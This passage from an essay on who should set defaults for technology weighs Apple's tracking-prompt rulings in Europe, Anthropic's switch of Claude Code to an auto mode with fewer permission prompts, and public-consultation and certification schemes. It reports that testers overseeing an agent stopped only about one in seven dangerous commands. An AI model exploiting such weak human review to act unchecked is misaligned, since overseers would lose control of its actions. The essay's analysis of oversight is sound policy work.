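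The authority objected to how Apple applied the rule. Agreeing to Apple's prompt didn't count as valid consent under French data protection law, so an app that wanted to track people also had to show its own consent form. Users therefore had to agree twice to allow tracking but refuse only once to block it. Apple's own adverts needed only one prompt. The CNIL, the French privacy regulator, told the authority that small changes would let one prompt serve both purposes without weakening users' protection. This undermines the defence that Apple had to apply the rule this way to protect privacy.

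The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reached much the same conclusion that December and fined Apple €98.6 million. It held that Apple should have let developers obtain consent in a single step.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), thought Apple might be breaking special German rules for very large digital companies by holding other firms to strict requirements that didn't apply to Apple. According to PPC Land, it also thought the tracking prompt steered people towards refusing while Apple's own prompt steered them towards agreeing. It cited the warning hand symbol, the word "tracking", the order of the buttons and the small space for an explanation.

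Apple rejected this but offered changes, which the authority made binding in August 2026. ZAW's *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach* (2026), a press release from one of the advertising associations that had complained, describes the outcome as a finding that Apple broke the law. But PPC Land reports that the case ended without a formal finding of infringement. ZAW's members would benefit from such a finding.

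Andreas Mundt, president of Germany's competition authority, said it was "expressly not our aim to help achieve the highest possible levels of consent". The German data protection authorities favoured Apple's prompt, partly because some apps don't obey the law. Apple also had some bargaining power. MacRumors' *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe* (2025) reports Apple's warning that lobbying might force it to withdraw the feature there, which would have left European users with less protection than before.

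| Country | Outcome so far | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | €150 million fine, March 2025 | Apple's appeal undecided |
| Italy | €98.6 million fine, December 2025 | Apple said it would appeal |
| Germany | Binding commitments, August 2026, no fine | In force for seven years once implemented, with an independent monitor |
| Poland and Romania | Competition proceedings | New prompt compulsory |

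The French appeal has produced only a procedural ruling, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*. In April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the associations that had brought the complaint.

### The new European prompt

Apple released the redesigned prompt with iOS 27.2 in late October 2026 (Tsai, 2026, *iOS 27.2 and iPadOS 27.2*). Rijo (2026) reports in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* that apps must use it in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania and may use it elsewhere in the European Union. In the full-screen prompt, apps ask to "link" a person's activity with other companies' data instead of to "track" it, and the refusal button now reads "Reject". Under the German commitments, app developers get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data.

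Researchers could now estimate how much of the earlier refusal came from Apple's wording by comparing opt-in rates in those five countries with rates outside the European Union, where the old prompt remains. The comparison would not separate the effect of the new wording from that of the longer explanations, but it would be better evidence than any so far.

An app can also ask again a year after the last answer. Apple applies this to acceptances as well as refusals, but an app that already has permission has little reason to ask again. As an invented example, suppose 20% of people agree at first and a tenth of those who have refused agree each year when asked again. After seven years, 62% would have agreed (1 − 0.8 × 0.9⁷). People can still switch off all requests, but a default is much weaker when one side can ask people to change it every year than when people have to confirm it only once.

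The authorities left the default in place, so an app still can't use the identifier until the user agrees. They mostly changed the wording of the question and the number of times people have to answer it. These changes came five and a half years after the prompt launched, even though the French complaint was filed before the launch. Small shops had lost customers long before then, and the fines don't compensate them. Authorities have even less time to respond to changes in AI products. Anthropic took Claude Code's auto mode from an optional preview to the default for many subscribers in five months.

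## Whether private companies may properly decide this through defaults

Anthropic gave many Claude Code users one week's notice that their agent would stop asking permission before most actions, and no outside body had to approve the change. Some default has to exist, because an agent that finds an old file when the user has said nothing about deleting files must either delete it or stop. Even with a choice screen, somebody decides which options it shows and what happens to people who close it. The dispute is over who sets the default, how they set it, and what people can do if it harms them.

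In *Power and AI* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who hold power over others have to justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they should be the ones to hold it. Good results can justify only what the power is used for. Auto mode may protect the average programmer better than permission prompts did, but Anthropic could still have introduced it in the wrong way or been the wrong body to decide.

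### Why developers might be the right people

The best-known defence of defaults is *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It describes a cafeteria manager who has to put some dish at the front of the counter. Any arrangement will affect what people eat, so Thaler and Sunstein think the manager may as well choose one that diners themselves would judge to be good for them, as long as the other dishes remain easy to reach. Claude Code largely meets the last condition, since one keystroke returns a user to Manual and people who had set their own starting mode kept it.

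That condition protects people who know there is a setting to change. It also assumes that the person choosing bears the consequences. An employee who stays at a low default savings rate ends up poorer herself, but if a clerk leaves her agent on automatic and it underpays a driver's claim, the driver loses the money. The clerk's freedom to change the setting doesn't protect the driver. Thaler and Sunstein's measure can't be applied here either, because the clerk and the driver may judge the same setting differently, and the measure gives no way to choose between their judgments.

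Developers also know more about their systems than anyone else, which is a good reason to involve them in the decision. Only Anthropic could see how many people had already switched off its permission prompts, and a regulator without that information might well have required more prompts. But part of this advantage comes only from holding the records, which a law could make developers share. Knowing how often an agent makes mistakes also doesn't settle how many mistakes are acceptable. Suppose automatic claims handling saves every customer a two-day wait but underpays one in 500. An engineer can measure both effects but has no special skill in judging whether the trade-off is fair to the customers who are underpaid.

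The argument that companies can act quickly is stronger. Anthropic can turn auto mode off remotely on the day somebody finds a serious flaw, whereas the French competition authority took more than four years to rule on Apple's tracking prompt. Companies can loosen a default just as fast as they can tighten one, but they could be required to wait, say, a month before loosening one while remaining free to tighten one at once. It is sometimes unclear which of the two a change does. Auto mode removed most prompts, but it also suspended the broad exceptions that many users had written for themselves, so for some people it tightened the settings.

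Competition disciplines developers too, but only over things customers notice, because customers who dislike one company's defaults can switch to another. Programmers notice an interruption every few minutes but may never notice a leaked file, so competition pushes companies towards fewer approval prompts whether or not that is safer. The driver isn't the developer's customer and so can't switch. Competition does preserve some variety, since anyone who wants to approve every action can do so as long as one good supplier offers that option.

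### Why they might not be

Lawrence Lessig, another legal scholar, argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates people just as law, social norms and prices do. An employee can break a law against deleting company records and defend herself in court, but if the software won't delete them, she never gets that chance and may not realise that anybody made a rule. Programmers, unlike legislators, don't have to publish their rules or vote on them.

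An autonomy setting fits Lessig's account only loosely, because users can find and change it. Preferences a model acquires in training fit much better, because people can hardly object to a choice they don't know about.

Kate Klonick's *The New Governors* (2018) examined how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter decided which posts to remove. The companies had built something like a legal system, with detailed rules and trained staff who applied them much as judges would, although no user had voted for any of it. Klonick found that the companies still responded to users, because their business depended on people continuing to post. AI developers face the same pressure, but, as with competition in general, it comes from users, and many of the people an agent affects are not users.

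The lack of a vote is not enough to condemn a default, because companies routinely make important choices without a public mandate. A carmaker's engineers, for example, decide how early a car warns of a collision. If a firm needed public authority to design its own product, most commerce would stop. But carmakers work under public safety standards, and governments take over defaults that matter enough. Since 2010, American banks have needed a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash-machine withdrawals and everyday debit card purchases. The fair complaint about AI defaults is that no public body yet does anything comparable for them.

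The complaint is more serious because companies that charge for AI by usage earn more when agents run longer, so they gain from defaults that allow it. On flat monthly plans, however, longer runs cost Anthropic more in computing, at least until customers reach their plan's limit and pay for a bigger one. The August change applied only to these plans, and customers who pay by usage got the new default later. Developers also lose customers when an agent wipes a database. They therefore have good reason to prevent sudden, visible harm to the people who pay them, but much less reason to prevent slow harm or harm to strangers.

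Those strangers are the hardest case for the developers. The driver chose neither the insurer's supplier nor its settings, and the clerk may have had no say either if her employer locked them. But before AI, the driver also had no say in which clerk read his claim or how tired she was, and the law let him dispute the result. A developer's default can also protect him. Anthropic's usage policy requires a human to review reduced claims, and the insurer would probably prefer not to pay for a reviewer. If developers stopped setting terms for their customers, the driver would lose this protection, which he never asked for and no legislature gave him.

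Another concern is that shared defaults make companies' practices uniform. When thousands of insurers write their own procedures, a bad one harms only that insurer's customers, and the other insurers provide a comparison. If they all accept one supplier's setting, a mistake in it affects all their customers, and no insurer is left for comparison. Developers can reply that uniformity has often been good for safety, as with the layout of a car's pedals, and that administrators may change most settings. This reply is persuasive for a visible control such as auto mode, but much less so for trained preferences, because administrators have no menu of alternatives to choose from.

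These arguments support different answers for different defaults. A developer has a decent claim to decide how often a coding agent interrupts the person whose files it is editing. Its claim is weak when someone other than the user bears the loss, or when nobody can see the setting. Several developers have tried to strengthen their claim by asking the public for input.

### Three attempts to ask the public

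For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online tool for proposing short statements and voting on other people's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers filtered the statements and turned the popular ones into training principles. They found that roughly half the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

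Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on its own. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe the question positively, while the other model refused. So the public's rules changed a default without making the model worse. The public's model was an experiment, and Anthropic kept its own rules, but in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

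OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) opens with "No single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave". OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. It had already run pilot studies of about that size, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Each participant read between five and twenty requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. A model then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models.

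People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of replies, as seems likely, two random rankings would agree half the time, so 80% is about three fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The comparison is also with one model's interpretation of the Spec, which OpenAI notes was probably influenced by earlier training on human preferences. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

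OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted amendments. In the other, a model found patterns of disagreement, proposed new wording and kept whatever raised the agreement score. The researcher picked up subtleties the model missed, such as the value participants placed on noticing an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but the model could handle far more material.

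OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. The reviewers had to consider dangers that participants ranking four replies had no reason to think about, such as a looser rule being used for political manipulation on a huge scale. That is a fair reason not to follow a survey automatically. But OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to higher-priority rules, so the public has least influence over the rules that users can't override. Nobody showed participants the final proposals to check that OpenAI had understood their views.

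Microsoft published its draft code of conduct for public comment before using it. Reuters reports that the company spent five or six months drafting it with help from experts, then took comments for six weeks from 14 September 2026. The open questions included how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. Parts of the draft directly concern delegation. According to Gibson, a model may not expand the goals its operator gave it, and any second AI system it passes work to must accept limits at least as strict and obey shutdown orders. The draft also has red lines that neither users nor deployers can cross, including a ban on helping with cyberattacks.

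| Exercise | Who took part | What changed | Who had the final word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | An experimental model, then one principle for Claude 3 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Some wording and principles in the Model Spec | OpenAI's internal review |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Experts, then anyone who commented | Not yet known; the revised code is for models from 2027 | Microsoft |

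All three companies made the final decisions themselves. The exercises can still have value, since a government that consults on a new rule does the same. But a court can make a government agency show that it considered the comments, and no one can require this of Microsoft.

The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI also concerned what a chatbot should say. Neither covered in any depth how much an agent should do before it checks with someone, and both treated participants as people who would use the model. Researchers would learn more about delegation by asking two groups the same question. For example, they could ask 500 claims clerks and 500 people with motor insurance whether an agent may reduce a payment without human review. If the groups disagreed sharply, that would be good evidence that a developer can't settle the matter by listening to its customers.

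### The European duties on human oversight

Legislators can instead decide when a human has to be involved. The European Union's AI Act does this for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants and assessing whether someone deserves credit. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

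Article 26 concerns deployers. An employer that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using it on them. The duty to tell workers addresses some of the complaint about people who never chose the system, but it doesn't give them a say in it.

The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed new dates: 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices. On that timetable, employers have about another year before the oversight duties apply to them.

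Even then, the Act will miss much of what developers decide through defaults. Its list of high-risk uses covers insurance only where AI assesses risk or sets prices for life and health policies, so it leaves out a motor insurer that has an agent settle the dented-door claim. European data protection law still gives the driver some right to human intervention when a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects him, but Anthropic's private policy requires more of the insurer than the AI Act does. The list also leaves out ordinary coding agents, so the Act did not address auto mode.

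Where the Act does apply, the design duty may not fall on the developer. If a bank builds a credit-scoring system on a general-purpose model, the bank probably becomes the provider of that system. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, unless they profile people. Anthropic's policy has a similar exemption for summaries and internal analysis, and both exemptions have the same weakness, since an early summary can shape the final decision.

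Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, but Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that this ability may achieve little. The testers could have stopped every dangerous command but stopped only about one in seven. A better rule would require deployers to measure what their reviewers catch. Airports already do something similar when X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons to check that screeners notice them. An insurer could insert one deliberately wrong recommendation into every hundred. A clerk who reviews 400 in an afternoon would see four of them. After ten afternoons, the insurer would know her catch rate to within about 15 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who clicks through everything.

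Even when regulators set a default themselves, companies can steer users out of it. *When Nudges Fail* (2013), by the legal scholar Lauren Willis, describes how American banks kept the default required by the overdraft rule but used persistent marketing and very easy ways to agree to get customers to leave it. The customers who overdrew most and brought in most of the fees were especially likely to opt in. A law that made Manual the default in coding agents could fail in the same way. Claude Code's prompts already included a button that approved a command and switched to auto mode, and a rule about the starting mode would not have removed it.

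### Certificates from an outside body

Feng and colleagues propose a narrower form of control. An outside body would give each agent a certificate stating the highest level of autonomy it may operate at, on their scale from operator to observer. The body could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent never goes above a certain level. The certifier would test the agent privately, then issue the certificate or send the case back.

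Certificates would help a deployer more than marketing does. The insurer could insist on an agent certified at level 4, meaning it gets a person's approval for every consequential step, and other companies' agents could read the certificate before working with it. Certificates might also improve safety testing. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that earns money by itself looks riskier than one that needs a single click to do the same, though the two are almost equally dangerous if the user always clicks.

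The proposal would miss most changes to defaults, because a certificate sets a maximum level and defaults usually change below it. Claude Code has long had a bypass mode that skips nearly all checks, so an accurate certificate would have given it the same very high level before and after August. The August change, which affected the most people, wouldn't have required a new certificate. To cover defaults, a certificate would have to record the level at which the product starts as well as the highest it can reach.

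Renewing certificates would also be difficult, because a new tool or working environment can invalidate one, and the Model Context Protocol lets a user add a tool in minutes. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates, but someone has to decide which updates are minor. If developers can choose and pay their certifiers, they will also be tempted to choose lenient ones.

### What administrative law can lend

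Legislatures have long faced a version of the developers' argument about knowledge. They delegate decisions to agencies that understand aviation or medicines better than they do, but those agencies may come to serve their own interests. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from how American law handles this problem and applies them to whether people should let AI systems govern AI, for example by setting the level of risk that triggers a safety evaluation. The lessons carry over reasonably well to companies, which are also expert and hard to check from outside, and may not share the public's aims.

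American law limits how Congress can delegate power to agencies. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and for questions of great importance it must grant the power in very clear words. The agency must then normally announce a proposed rule, accept comments and give its reasons. Courts often can't tell whether the agency got the science right, but they can check that it looked at the evidence and that it acted on the reasons it gives, so a justification made up afterwards doesn't count. A court faulted the Pentagon on much the same grounds, finding that its only written rationale for punishing Anthropic came after two of its three actions.

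This is useful because outsiders will rarely be able to judge a classifier's accuracy better than its maker, but they can judge whether the maker published reasons in time, whether the evidence bears on those reasons, and whether anyone affected had a chance to object. One of Caputo's examples, ChatGPT's automatic routing of questions to models that use different amounts of computing, is close to a default. Caputo suggests that if access to computing becomes essential to modern life, people may need enforceable rights over how companies or governments allocate it.

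An agency acts under a statute that elected officials passed and can repeal. No legislature told Anthropic what auto mode was for, so the company set its own goal. A developer could copy every procedure in administrative law and answer Lazar's question about how it uses its power, but it would still not have shown why it is entitled to that power. Caputo also warns that the analogy is preliminary and that courts are currently changing the law it rests on.

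### Five questions about the August change

The procedural lessons suggest a test for any default that affects how much people delegate. Did the company publish its reasons? Does independent evidence support them? Did people get enough notice to respond? Can they refuse in practice? Could an outside body review the decision? The following assessment applies these questions to Anthropic's switch to auto mode on 14 August 2026.

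| Question | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | A long announcement with figures, a week before the change | Met |
| Independent evidence | Outside firms ran some tests, which Anthropic commissioned | Partly met |
| Notice | Seven days for individuals and teams; about seven weeks for Enterprise | Partly met |
| A usable way to refuse | A keystroke for users and a central switch for administrators | Met for users, not for others |
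| Outside review | None | Not met |

Anthropic justified the change well, explaining it in advance, giving figures that outsiders could criticise, and stating that longer uninterrupted runs were part of the purpose. The announcement also shows how much can depend on the standard a company picks. Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". That is a sensible standard for a product with many average users. A careful reviewer, or somebody whose data is on a server the agent can reach, might have asked for a higher standard, and the announcement doesn't explain why Anthropic's should be used instead of theirs.

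The evidence was better than companies usually offer, since outside firms tested auto mode with some attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. But Anthropic chose and paid the firms, published the results, and did the comparison of real sessions itself. Letting an independent group draw its own sample from the session records would be a real improvement. Anthropic has shown this is feasible by letting three outside groups query its conversation data.

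The people with the fewest resources got the least notice. A large company with a security department had from 7 August until 25 September to study the change, about seven times as long as a freelancer on a Pro plan. There may be a good practical reason, since an administrator has to prepare hundreds of staff and a freelancer only has to press a key. But the developer announced the change as a settled decision and didn't ask for comments. Microsoft set a better precedent by consulting for six weeks on a text that no model yet used.

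The best feature of the change, at least for the programmer, is being able to refuse it by pressing a key. Users who had not set their own starting mode also got a notice inside the product. A company that shares a server with the programmer's employer, or a customer whose records are on it, had no such option.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have delayed or reversed the decision. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds through a separate trust, is a partial model for outside review. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its advice on general policy does not. A similar board for AI defaults might receive a developer's evidence a month before the developer loosened a default and publish an opinion, but have no power to veto the change. If auto mode prevents as much harm as Anthropic's figures suggest, such a delay in August would have left people with the worse protection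 for another month.

How many of the five conditions a default should meet depends on what it can do and to whom. For a coding agent that mostly edits its user's own files, published reasons and an easy way to refuse are nearly enough, and the lack of outside review is tolerable. The old Manual default would hardly have met the conditions better. The best evidence about it was poor, and Anthropic published that evidence only while preparing to replace the default.

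The extension to most Claude apps in late October is harder to defend by the same test. Anthropic again gave individuals about a week and emailed Enterprise administrators in advance. The published safety figures covered only Claude Code, but people use the apps for letters, calendars and accounts, where an agent is more likely to deal with other people. Separate evidence from the apps and a period for comments would have been worth a few weeks' wait.
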